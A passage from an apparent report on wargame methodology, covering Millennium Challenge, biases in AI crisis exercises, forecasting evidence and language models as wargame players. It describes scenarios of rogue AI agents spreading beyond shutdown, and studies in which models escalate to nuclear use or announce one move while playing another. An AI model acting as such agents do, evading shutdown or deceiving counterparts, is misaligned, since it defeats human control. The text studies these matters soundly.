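A game also puts pressure on people to act. Rubel observes that military games, unlike chess, have to finish on a fixed day. Directors therefore skip to the next phase and assume decisions the players never made. In Millennium Challenge, the organisers wanted to see how quickly blue's commander could plan a raid, but events were moving too slowly. Kernan said they "forced him into a very risky environment" and shortened the time available. This was a fair way to test planning under pressure, but it could not show that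 a commander with more time would choose such a raid.

Players also learn to exploit a game's artificial features. A naval officer playing a computerised training game kept his radars off until the turns suddenly became shorter, because he had worked out that this meant missiles were on their way. He timed it very well, but he would not have had that cue at sea.

### Playing a stereotype, and not knowing enough

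People who play an adversary may give it their own habits, a mistake known as mirror imaging. The intelligence staff in Millennium Challenge's control group assumed that once blue had destroyed red's communications network, red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which blue could intercept. Van Riper had planned for this, and his forces used couriers for sensitive messages and lights on control towers to direct aircraft. His officers also knew one another well enough to act without detailed orders. The controllers accepted this only after he explained it at length.

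A fixed idea of the enemy can be just as restrictive. Van Riper announced that he would use nerve gas if blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director refused to allow it because it did not fit the "persona" of the general Van Riper was playing, although the adversary profile Van Riper was working from included the use of chemical weapons. Kernan later gave reporters a practical reason, saying that real commanders would have waited for the contamination to clear, but he had the aircraft for only 36 hours.

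How much a stereotype matters depends on the purpose of the game. Downes-Martin argues that organisers who want to know how blue copes with a dangerous enemy can ignore red's culture and let red use its capabilities as effectively as possible. If they want to learn what a foreign government would decide, Americans playing that government are a poor source of evidence.

Players who overestimate their own knowledge can also mislead organisers. In Unified Course 04, a US military wargame on new concepts, several players claimed world-class expertise in 20 or more of them. Hardly anyone can be an expert in one concept that is still new, let alone 20. If organisers accept such claims, they may report that experts found a concept unworkable when the players were beginners struggling to use it.

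### Secret and changing capabilities

Players in a naval game can assume that the sea will behave as it did last time, but players in a cyber game can't assume the same of cyberspace. Kollars and Schechter (2021), in *Pathologies of obfuscation*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, compare cyberspace to an ocean that might freeze for three hours and then dry up for 20 minutes. The Naval War College played a game about critical infrastructure in 2017 and again in 2019. The financial sector rapidly adopted cloud computing between the two games, which were less than two years apart. If the players in 2019 made different decisions, that change could have been the reason.

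Knowledge about cyber weapons is also scattered. Security companies collect data from their clients, the Pentagon keeps its own in separate secret programmes, and some hackers sell what they know. Designers can look up roughly how likely a cruise missile is to hit its target, but they have no agreed figure for a piece of malware, so they often write a menu of attacks or a set of cards and choose the numbers themselves.

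These guesses can have a large effect on the results. Suppose a card gives an attack a 60 per cent chance of success, and a player's plan needs two such attacks to succeed in a row. The plan will work 36 per cent of the time in the game, but if the true chance for each attack is 30 per cent, it would work only 9 per cent of the time in reality. Doubling the chance on the card makes the plan four times as likely to succeed, so the reported success of cyberattacks in the game may mainly reflect the numbers on the cards.

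Some organisers rely on experts in the white cell instead. Kollars and Schechter warn that these experts may have nothing to do, or may have to make up data on the spot. They recommend using simple approximations that players can understand and being open about how adjudicators reach their decisions, which makes the guesses visible but doesn't make them more accurate.

Secrecy keeps many people who know about cyber systems out of the games, because the systems are classified, according to INFORMS (2018), the professional society for operations research. Secrecy can also rule out moves. When red asked again to use chemical weapons in Millennium Challenge, the controllers refused because blue's response would have involved information too highly classified for the exercise, not because of what a real enemy would do.

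In an unclassified exercise, an official who knows about a secret capability may have to act as if it did not exist. When participants ask for a capability, the notetaker therefore cannot tell whether the government lacks it or has it but nobody present was free to say so.

### Assumptions about AI

Designers of AI exercises have even less evidence to work from, because they are often describing systems that nobody has built. They have to decide how capable the AI is at each of several tasks. Robot Insurgency's agents can break into networks, control vehicles and take over factories. But an agent might be very good at breaking into networks and still be unable to keep a factory running. The government would then have a serious cybersecurity problem but would not face a rival with its own industry.

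Designers also have to decide whether the AI has goals. Participants in Robot Insurgency wanted to better understand a rogue agent's "motivations and psychology", which assumes it has something like a psychology. If the agents were merely carrying out a badly written instruction, investigators might learn more from the instruction and the agents' activity logs. The AI Futures exercise handles this uncertainty more openly by drawing the AI's goals at random, although someone still has to set the odds.

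The assumed pace of progress affects which policies look useful. Treaties, laws and new agencies take years, so they nearly always seem too slow in a scenario that lasts weeks. An after-action report might conclude that governments cannot rely on diplomacy, when the designers had in effect decided this by choosing a short timeline. The same negotiations might succeed if they began two years before the crisis.

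Whether people can switch the AI off may be the most important assumption. By the second turn of Robot Insurgency, the agents have already spread too widely for shutting down one data centre to stop them, so the exercise doesn't test whether a government could contain rogue agents earlier. The participants' doubts about shutting down robots and vehicles are better evidence, because participants raised these doubts in the first turn, before they knew that AI agents were responsible. The doubts came from what participants knew, or thought they knew, about government and industry. Researchers could check them by asking manufacturers which machines they can disable remotely.

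The word AGI can hide several of these assumptions. Participants may define it differently, as in Two Moonshots. If six of them support emergency powers "once AGI arrives", the notes may show agreement that does not exist. Designers can avoid this by listing what the system can and cannot do.

### An audit of Robot Insurgency

Changing an exercise's stipulations one at a time can show which of its recommendations depend on them. Robot Insurgency stipulates that nobody controls the agents, that they do not communicate and that they have already spread worldwide.

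| Stipulation | Changed to | Still makes sense | Needs rethinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody controls the agents | A government or criminal group controls them | Tracing the attack; backup systems for finance, food and health care; deterring other states | Studying the agents' motives; new rules of engagement for an autonomous enemy |
| The agents are silent | They make demands and offer to negotiate | Rapid analysis of the AI model; backup systems; targeted shutdown | Immediate counterattack |
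| The agents have spread worldwide | They are still in a few data centres | Rapid analysis; help from AI companies; isolating infected data centres | Electromagnetic pulse weapons; wide shutdowns; replacing compromised communications |

The case for rapid analysis of the AI model depends least on the scenario's assumptions. The government would want to know what the agents can do and how to stop them, regardless of who controls them or how far they have spread. The case for backup systems also depends little on those assumptions, although they would be less urgent if the agents were still confined to a few buildings.

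The back channel to China is harder to classify because its purpose depends on who, if anyone, controls the agents. If uncontrolled agents were spreading worldwide, the two governments would use it to coordinate their defences. If the Chinese government controlled the agents, the channel could still help to prevent a war, but the people using it would need different authority and would have much less reason to trust what they heard.

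If the agents could talk, somebody would need authority to negotiate with them, and officials would need ways to check whether they were telling the truth. Neither need appears in the exercise's findings, because participants had no reason to raise them when the agents were silent. An audit can therefore reveal missing recommendations as well as weak ones.

A recommendation can pass the audit without being a discovery, since most security experts would probably have supported backup systems before they heard about Robot Insurgency. The audit is also only an argument about what would make sense in the changed scenario, and real participants might respond differently.

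### How to expose the assumptions

Organisers can find out what participants already believed by asking them to write down their beliefs before the briefing and again at the end. Suppose 13 participants estimate the chance that the government could disable the most dangerous robots within a day. If ten of them put it below 20 per cent at the start and 11 do so at the end, the exercise has barely changed their views, even though the notetaker will have heard a near-consensus. If the number rises from three to 11, the organisers should find out whether an argument persuaded people or whether they absorbed the scenario's premise.

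Downes-Martin recommends surveying players when they register, partly because of the claims of expertise in Unified Course 04. He also cites research showing that people cannot reliably say how they would have decided with different information, which is a good reason not to rely on their memories after the exercise. This evidence is indirect and does not show that a survey makes an exercise's conclusions more accurate, but the survey takes only a few minutes.

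The organisers should also keep a log of assumptions, including those they make during play. Each entry would give the assumption, who chose it and why, and which results depend on it. Rubel recommends that umpires record the major assumptions behind their rulings so that analysts can trace outcomes to their causes. The outdated figure for night missions shows what can happen without such a record. Van Riper's report quotes dated messages from the controllers, which let readers see when the scripting began and what it changed.

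Someone outside the project should then review the log. In *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017) recommend an independent board with the power to examine a game's assumptions, adjudication and analysis. They cite research on scientific fraud, which found that culprits usually thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure and worked in fields where nobody expected exact replication. The group of 17 experienced practitioners thought all three conditions applied to wargaming, but stressed that this does not prove any particular game is deceptive. They based their advice on professional experience, not on a trial of review boards.

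Paired runs that differ in one premise, as in an experimental wargame, provide stronger evidence. In the game run by Schneider and colleagues, only teams told they could hack the enemy's nuclear command went on to use nuclear weapons, so one line in a handout can matter a great deal. RAND could run Robot Insurgency four times with silent agents and four times with agents that offer to negotiate. Eight runs could show a complete split, for example if only the groups facing silent agents recommended a counterattack. A smaller difference would take many more runs to detect, so organisers should start with the premise that most of their recommendations depend on.

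Downes-Martin argues that a single game can provide evidence only against a proposal, because it follows one path through an enormous number of possible decisions. This is a little too strong, since one success shows that a proposal can work under the game's rules. But he is right that organisers learn more by looking for weaknesses, and they need an opponent who is free to find them.

A red cell needs real freedom to do this, though Kernan was right that no exercise can do without limits. Organisers can write the limits down before play, with a reason for each. If red wins too early, they can restart the game, but they should report the first result separately from any later one. Downes-Martin and colleagues add that blue must be able to lose. They suggest putting the sponsor on the red team, away from blue and adjudication. Anderson and Dilegge would also keep a concept's developers from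 running or analysing the game.

Robot Insurgency has no red cell. RAND could ask someone to play the agents, deciding where they spread and whether they speak, while a separate expert rules on what is technically possible. That player would bring assumptions about AI too, so different people should take the role in different runs. The main evidence for giving red this much freedom is the first attack in Millennium Challenge, which exposed a failure of blue's intelligence within days. But nobody played the same game with a red cell that was restricted from the start, so we don't know whether blue's staff would have missed that attack as well.

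## Do these exercises improve forecasts?

Most designers of AI exercises say their aim is to prepare people for the future, not to predict it. The evidence on whether exercises can also predict is mixed. In experiments, groups that acted out a real dispute correctly predicted its outcome about twice as often as people who only read about it. But when political experts imagined scenarios in detail, their probability estimates became less accurate.

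### Can a designer avoid predicting?

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes its AI scenarios as "not predictive". Its *Advanced AI Possible Futures* is meant to show policymakers plausible paths and the decisions that matter along them. This modesty is reasonable because nobody can check a forecast about AGI against past cases, and officials can usefully practise for a crisis that will probably never happen.

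Designers make predictions when they choose their scenarios. CFG began with nine yes-or-no features of the future, such as whether a binding international safety agreement exists. These gave 512 combinations, and CFG discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Judging a combination implausible is a forecast. For example, CFG ruled out an AI arms race between the United States and China before AI greatly speeds up AI research, because it thought governments would not see enough at stake until then. It also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models do not lead to large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. Readers could easily mistake this choice for a prediction, since such models lead to misuse in every remaining scenario that includes them.

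An after-action report can turn into a forecast when it says what people "would" do. Predd and colleagues report that participants in Two Moonshots who believed in a first-mover advantage advocated a more aggressive response, which describes what happened in the exercise. A briefing that says officials with this belief would respond more aggressively makes a forecast about people who were not there, and it will be wrong if they turn out to be cautious. Advice involves prediction too, because every policy rests on a claim about what will happen, as fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* points out. For example, anyone who recommends a back channel to China assumes that Beijing would answer.

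An exercise designer can decline to say how likely a crisis is, but can hardly avoid predicting how people would behave in one. Researchers can test these predictions about behavior.

### Acting out real disputes

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared three ways of predicting what the parties to a conflict would decide. Green used six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise, and gave everyone a description of the situation, the roles of the people involved and a list of possible decisions. One group picked the decision they thought most likely. Game theorists did the same, drawing on their expertise. Role-players each took one part, met the other parties and negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within an hour. Green counted each role-playing group's decision as its forecast.

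| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists and a government, over financial support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| A manufacturer's proposal to a distributor | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| American football players and team owners, over revenue | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| A steel company's investment | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| A drug company's response to a dangerous product | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
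| Nurses and hospital management, over pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

The role-players were mostly students with no special knowledge of the disputes. A follow-up, *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), used eight conflicts, five of them from earlier research. Role-play predictions were right 62 per cent of the time, but the game theorists no longer did better than students using unaided judgement, scoring 31 per cent to the students' 32 per cent.

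Critics can fairly say that Green's study was a weak test of game theory. Only 21 of the 558 people he invited sent forecasts, and some of the others replied that game theory did not suit the problems or that the descriptions lacked detail. When students with some training in game theory rated the forecasters' explanations for signs that they had applied it, the average was 2.2 out of ten. Scott Armstrong, whose earlier experiments supplied much of Green's data, argues in his commentary, *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, that the design favoured game theory and that the true advantage of role-play over it is probably larger than Green found. The comparison with unaided judgement matters more to a wargame's sponsor, because the usual alternative to a game is to read the briefing and think.

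The small number of conflicts is a bigger limitation. Green's 158 role-play forecasts came from only six disputes, and he wanted to know how well the method would work on others. Role-play beat unaided judgement in all six, which would happen one time in 64 if the two methods were equally good, so the result is fairly strong. Role-play beat the game theorists in five of the six, and a result at least that good would happen by chance about one time in nine.

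Most of the disputes were also about pay or business, and none was an international crisis. The list of options always included the right answer. Someone writing a description after the event may also unintentionally emphasise the facts that turned out to matter. The football case is reassuring on this point, because Armstrong based it on press reports from before the negotiations, and role-play still did well. The designers of an AI exercise don't have such reports, so they have to invent the crisis, the technology and often the options.

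Green's results therefore support acting out a conflict that has already begun, when the parties and their choices are known. They don't show that a game can predict whether a conflict will occur. They also support running the exercise with several groups, since a single group was wrong 36 per cent of the time on average, but in five of the six conflicts most groups were right.

### When imagining makes everything seem likelier

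The main evidence against using scenarios for forecasting comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) analysed thousands of predictions by political experts. In one experiment, summarised by Econlib (2006), Tetlock asked experts to imagine many ways Canada might break up or Japan's economy might develop. Beforehand, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 per cent, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent. The experts also raised their estimates for events that did not happen, so their forecasts became less accurate as well as less consistent.

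The effect was strongest among specialists in the subject whom Tetlock classed as "foxes", open-minded people who draw on many ideas. "Hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, tended to dismiss the odd possibilities. In Tetlock's other work, foxes were usually the better forecasters. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, foxes who were surprised by events changed their estimates by 59 per cent of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19 per cent for hedgehogs. Foxes' willingness to change their minds helped them learn from real events, but it also seems to have made them too responsive to imagined ones.

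When participants in an AI exercise study an elaborate crisis and then discuss how it came about, they do something similar to what Tetlock's experts did. Tetlock did not test wargames directly, though, because his experts did not play roles or face an opponent.

Suppose an official forecasts the year after an American company announces AGI. She starts with three possible outcomes and then, during an exercise, thinks about how two of them might come about.

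| Outcome | First estimate | Estimates for each route | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military clash with China | 20% | Over Taiwan, 15%; after a cyberattack, 15%; after an accident at sea, 15% | 45% |
| Agreement with China, no clash | 30% | After an AI accident, 20%; at a summit, 15%; through technical talks, 10% | 45% |
| Neither | 50% | Not discussed | 50% |
| Total | 100% | | 140% |

The official has given each route a sizeable probability without reducing the others, so her new figures add up to 140 per cent. Each looks reasonable by itself, and after an hour on a vivid story about Taiwan, 15 per cent may even feel cautious. Dividing every figure by 1.4 brings the total back to 100 per cent but leaves the clash at 32 per cent instead of 20, although she has learned nothing new about China. Nobody writes a scenario in which nothing happens, so "neither" has fallen to 36 per cent.

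Splitting an outcome into parts can also correct a mistake. If the official had never considered an accident at sea, her original 20 per cent may have been too low. Schelling played games to find such overlooked possibilities. To check whether a higher estimate is a correction or an illusion, the official could split the quiet outcome as carefully as the dramatic ones and keep the total at 100 per cent.

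Detail misleads people in another way. A story with several steps can't be more probable than any one of them, because it comes true only if all of them do. If *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are the steps,

P(story) = P(*A*₁) × P(*A*₂, given *A*₁) × … × P(*A*ₙ, given all the earlier steps)

Adding a step to a scenario can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged, because the steps' probabilities are multiplied together and none is greater than 1. Suppose that, after the company's announcement, China starts a crash programme (60 per cent), the United States responds by cutting off all chip exports (50 per cent), China quarantines Taiwan (40 per cent), and ships exchange fire (50 per cent). Each percentage is the chance of that step if the earlier ones have happened. The whole story has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6 per cent. It seems more likely than that because each step explains the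 next.

The official could still be right to put the chance of a clash at 20 per cent, because other scenarios also end in a clash. It would be a mistake to treat this scenario as the likely future, or to dismiss the danger of a clash because this one scenario is improbable.

### Remembered successes

Green opens his 2002 paper with an anecdote from New Zealand. In 1999 the government split up the rest of its former electricity monopoly, and a rival company, Contact Energy, wanted to know how the new market would behave. Its executives played the managers of the generating companies in trading simulations. The play was so unlike what they expected of the real market that they ignored it. A manager later told Green that the role-play "had already foretold the future".

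The story is a good reason to run an experiment, as Green did, but it is weak evidence that role-play works. A company whose role-play had been wrong would have had less reason to mention it. Suppose 50 organisations each run a game, and each game's main result has a 10 per cent chance of coming true by luck. About five will come true, and the chance that none will is 0.5 per cent. If people remember the five and forget the 45, gaming will seem very good at predicting the future. To judge the method, we need to know how many games were wrong, and hardly anyone records that.

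Admiral Nimitz's tribute to the Naval War College's games on war with Japan is weak evidence that they predicted the war, because the more ways the players fought that war in the games, the more likely it was that one game would resemble whatever happened. An officer in 1940 could not have known which game that would be. A fair test would take the results of all the games in order, state what each implied about the coming war, and count the failures as well as the successes. The games may still have been excellent preparation, because practising for many possible battles can help an officer who doesn't know which one he will fight.

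The first Sigma game of 1964 is more impressive because it ended in a long war in Vietnam with more than 500,000 American troops, and the real deployment did not pass 500,000 until 1968. But if the control team already expected bombing to fail, its members could have written the same forecast in a memo. The second game's similar result adds little evidence if its controllers held the same opinions.

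A fair assessment of the Sigma games' accuracy would have to include every game and compare their forecasts with those intelligence analysts were making at the time without a game. Even a correct forecast may not help if nobody acts on it. General LeMay disputed the result, much as Contact Energy's executives rejected the result of their exercise, and the United States went on to escalate the war.

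### AI 2027 as a forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025 and, unlike CFG, said their goal was predictive accuracy. They listed four things that a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 got right, including limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. They said it also got "many things wrong" but did not list them.

The new scenario makes predictions specific enough for others to score. It predicted impressive but unreliable AI agents in 2025. By early 2026, AI would be helping the leading American company improve its algorithms 50 per cent faster. In mid-2026, China would begin to nationalise its AI research, and almost half of the country's AI computing power would serve a single collective. During 2027, AI would go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at every task.

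Eli Lifland and his co-authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI when they wrote *AI 2027*, but their median dates were later. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20 per cent chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably come later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. He accepts that vague statements are more likely to be true, but argues that a specific hypothesis can be valuable even if unlikely.

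*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the estimate to about 75 per cent, using data up to July. They had predicted a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, but the best model reached 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion forecast. They judged most of the descriptive predictions for 2025 to be on schedule. They were grading their own work, but they published each prediction and how they scored it, so others can check the grades.

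The authors' dates first moved later and then earlier again:

| When they made the forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Most likely in 2027, but medians later |
| Start of 2026 | A company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones | Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | A company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones | Kokotajlo gave a 50 per cent chance of this before 2029 |
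| November 2026 | The same | All the authors of the update think it likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |

The April 2026 change comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had already objected to press accounts of earlier revisions and said that their estimates had shifted gradually. The revisions are not a fault in themselves, because forecasters should change their dates when evidence arrives.

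The latest update was abrupt. METR, which evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts this measure five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 per cent. The size of the miss suggests that the model was flawed, and they are now looking for the cause. The new dates are also uncertain, because they depend heavily on METR's estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the figure were 1.3 and AI's share were still 80 per cent, AI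 would have sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.24.

*AI 2027* has therefore done fairly well so far, but probably not mainly because of the roughly 25 tabletop exercises that informed it. The authors say that their predictions for 2025 and 2026 relied heavily on extending trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. The exercises presumably had more influence on how governments and companies behave in the story, and most of that behaviour comes in 2027. The boldest prediction about such behaviour to fall due so far was that China would nationalise AI research in mid-2026, and there is no sign that this has happened.

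### Combining games with forecasts

An exercise would be easier to score if participants gave probabilities as well as advice. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three one-day workshops in which 36 people, including nuclear experts, country specialists and skilled forecasters, considered crises set in 2029. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance that it would pass from one threshold to another, starting with 100 more deaths and ending with a nuclear attack on a US state. They discussed how each step might happen but kept their estimates private to prevent copying.

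Participants' estimates varied enormously. For one crisis with China, the highest and lowest probabilities of an attack on a US state differed by a factor of about 10²⁰. Participants said in discussion that escalation was very hard to predict, yet their estimates implied, on average, a 70 to 75 per cent chance that any such attack would come by the route they thought most likely. They also disagreed about the most likely route, naming five to eight for each crisis. A discussion without numbers could have hidden both problems.

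Carnegie attributes the spread to real disagreement about escalation rather than to the method. This is only partly convincing, because multiplying a chain of estimates enlarges every difference. If one participant gives each of five steps a 10 per cent chance and another gives each step 1 per cent, their estimates differ by a factor of ten at each step but by a factor of 100,000 overall (one in 100,000 against one in ten billion). The exercise also limited participants to estimating the steps between neighbouring thresholds, which Carnegie admits may have biased them against sudden jumps.

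Participants' probability estimates had little effect on their advice. Near the end of the later workshops, participants learned which step, by their own estimates, would be most useful to make less likely. They often struggled to think of a way to do so, and Carnegie suspects that they recommended what they would have recommended anyway. Carnegie suggests combining forecasting with wargames by asking both teams for probabilities during play, to see how the estimates change and whether the teams disagree. Given the results of Tetlock's experiment, a rise in an estimate during play should not count as a better forecast unless someone can say what the players learned.

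RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends using forecasts to choose and organise scenarios instead of arguing over exact dates. Military planners similarly prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The review also recommends that governments agree in advance on signs that would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI completing weeks-long software projects without help.

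Probabilities still matter when money is limited, but they may not need to be precise. If a measure costs $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage in a crisis, it is worth buying when the chance of the crisis is above 1 per cent. One official who puts the chance at 3 per cent and another who puts it at 30 per cent can agree to buy it. But if their estimates lie on either side of 1 per cent, an exercise that inflates them could change the decision.

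Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional questions, because an official who hears that an event has a 20 per cent chance learns little about what would change that chance. For the back channel to China, forecasters could estimate the chance that Washington and Beijing would share technical information within a week of an attack by rogue AI agents, with and without a tested channel. If their estimates were 40 and 15 per cent, the 25-point difference would be their estimate of the channel's effect. They could also forecast whether the two governments will test such a channel by the end of 2027, which can be checked.

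Green's experiments suggest that forecasters could estimate how likely a crisis is, while repeated role-plays could show what people do once it has begun. If forecasters put the chance of the crisis at 5 per cent and 12 out of 20 groups (60 per cent) recommend a counterattack, the estimated chance of a crisis followed by a counterattack is 0.05 × 0.6, or 3 per cent. The 60 per cent would depend on the details of the scenario, so organisers should vary those details between groups and report how much the figure changes.

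## Can language models replace the players?

Organising the same role-play for 20 groups of people could take months. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could play it hundreds of times in a few hours. They can now play every role in a wargame, but nobody has shown that they choose as people would, and adding one sentence to their instructions can change their choices a great deal. Games between models are therefore better evidence about the models than about human decisions, and that evidence matters because governments have begun to use the models.

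### Four jobs in a wargame

Writing the scenario is the least risky job to give a model, because a designer can correct its mistakes before the game starts. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that models could draft injects, prepare answers to questions players might ask, and check the scenario for contradictions.

An adjudicator's mistakes are harder to repair, because play continues from them. According to War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, a few seminars at the college have used models to speed up adjudication, after earlier games with strict rules produced mixed results. An adjudicator in an open-ended game has to invent outcomes nobody planned. Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* that language models' habit of making things up, usually a defect, is useful here.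 But a model that overrates cyberattacks may do so in every run, whereas different human umpires would make different mistakes.

A model can also play a side itself or advise human players, who are free to ignore it. The case for using models as players is largely about cost. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* notes that the best players are often overbooked and that flying them around the world for a game of one to three days is expensive.

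Organisers have more to check when a game is more open. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 unclassified studies of AI in wargames and classified them partly by how much creativity the players and adjudicators had. When the moves and rules are fixed, the only error a model can make is a bad choice of move, but in a game played in ordinary language, its output can also include a weapon that doesn't exist, misinterpret an order or fail to account for a treaty.

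### How a language-model player works

Organisers turn a language model into a player by writing a role into its prompt, the text it responds to. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) did this for a nuclear crisis between two invented states. President Alpha, who was cautious and concerned about image, led the state with better technology, while the unpredictable and ambitious Premier Beta led the one with the larger army. Each prompt also described both sides' forces and gave an intelligence assessment of the rival leader.

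A model has no access to earlier turns unless the program includes them in the prompt. Payne's program gave recent moves the most weight and older ones progressively less, but kept any major betrayal in the prompt.

The models chose from a menu of 30 moves, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The menu described the moves without numbers or rankings. Other designs let models write their own moves, which a person or another model then has to interpret.

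Each turn had four steps:

1. Each model assessed the situation, the rival's credibility and its own abilities.
2. It predicted the rival's next move.
3. It announced a move and then chose its real one, which could be different.
4. The program revealed both real moves at once, updated territory and forces, and added the results to the record.

Nuclear moves also carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that pushed them one to three steps higher. Only the side responsible learned that it was an accident.

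This procedure produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, far more than most human players record. The models wrote their assessments before choosing, but the assessments may not have caused the choices. In some games, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 accurately described its worsening position but kept choosing restraint.

### The first alarms

For *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run invented countries in a simulated conflict. According to the team's policy brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, all five models escalated in some form, in ways that were hard to predict, and in some cases they used nuclear weapons. The worst was the only one its developer had not trained with human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to make it more helpful and less harmful.

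Those results could not show whether people would have done the same. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine*, giving the same US-China crisis to language models and to teams drawn from 214 national security experts. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) say more cautiously that the models' responses "can be" more aggressive, and add that the game had no nuclear options.

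Models are also inconsistent. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a prompt or running it again changed the models' decisions.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Each of Payne's three models played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for 21 games in all. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike on the rival's homeland.

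| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | Never |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | Twice, both through accidents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | Once, by choice |

The wins exclude games against a copy of the same model.

GPT-5.2 changed most when the scenario set a deadline. Without one, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game to the other models, but with one it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. It won six of its 12 games against other models, all with deadlines, which would happen only about 3 per cent of the time if the wins were spread at random. But the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne admits that the study cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest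 of the scenario.

In Payne's *Shall we play a game*, from King's College London, no model chose any of the eight moves that gave ground, from a minimal concession to complete surrender. Payne writes that losing models "escalated or died trying", and suggests that training may make models unable to capitulate, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The rules offer a simpler explanation. The side that makes the more forceful move gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a lead of five points wins. A model that concedes while its rival presses on therefore loses territory, and it can see this in the record of earlier turns. Concessions can end real crises, but in this game they mostly brought the conceding side closer to defeat.

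Payne also warns that 21 games are too few to establish every pattern, that the scenarios are a small sample of possible crises, and that newer models may behave differently. The tournament also had no human players for comparison. People playing SIGNAL, the online game described earlier, used nuclear weapons in about 73 per cent of games, so a high rate of nuclear use in an artificial game is not unique to language models.

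### One decision at a time

Jensen and colleagues tested eight models without an opponent or later turns, asking each to recommend a course of action in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Each escalation scenario offered five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers produced 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences, such as one saying that the state's survival was at stake. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order.

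Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its escalation answers. They recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

The 2 per cent and Payne's 95 per cent measure different things, because one counts answers and the other counts games. An average game in the tournament had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

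1 − 0.98³¹ = 0.47, or 47 per cent

Reaching 95 per cent would require a chance of about 9 per cent at each decision. This calculation assumes that decisions in a game are independent, which they are not really, but it shows that the gap between the studies is much smaller than it looks. The choice of models cannot fully explain the remaining gap, because both studies included GPT-5.2.

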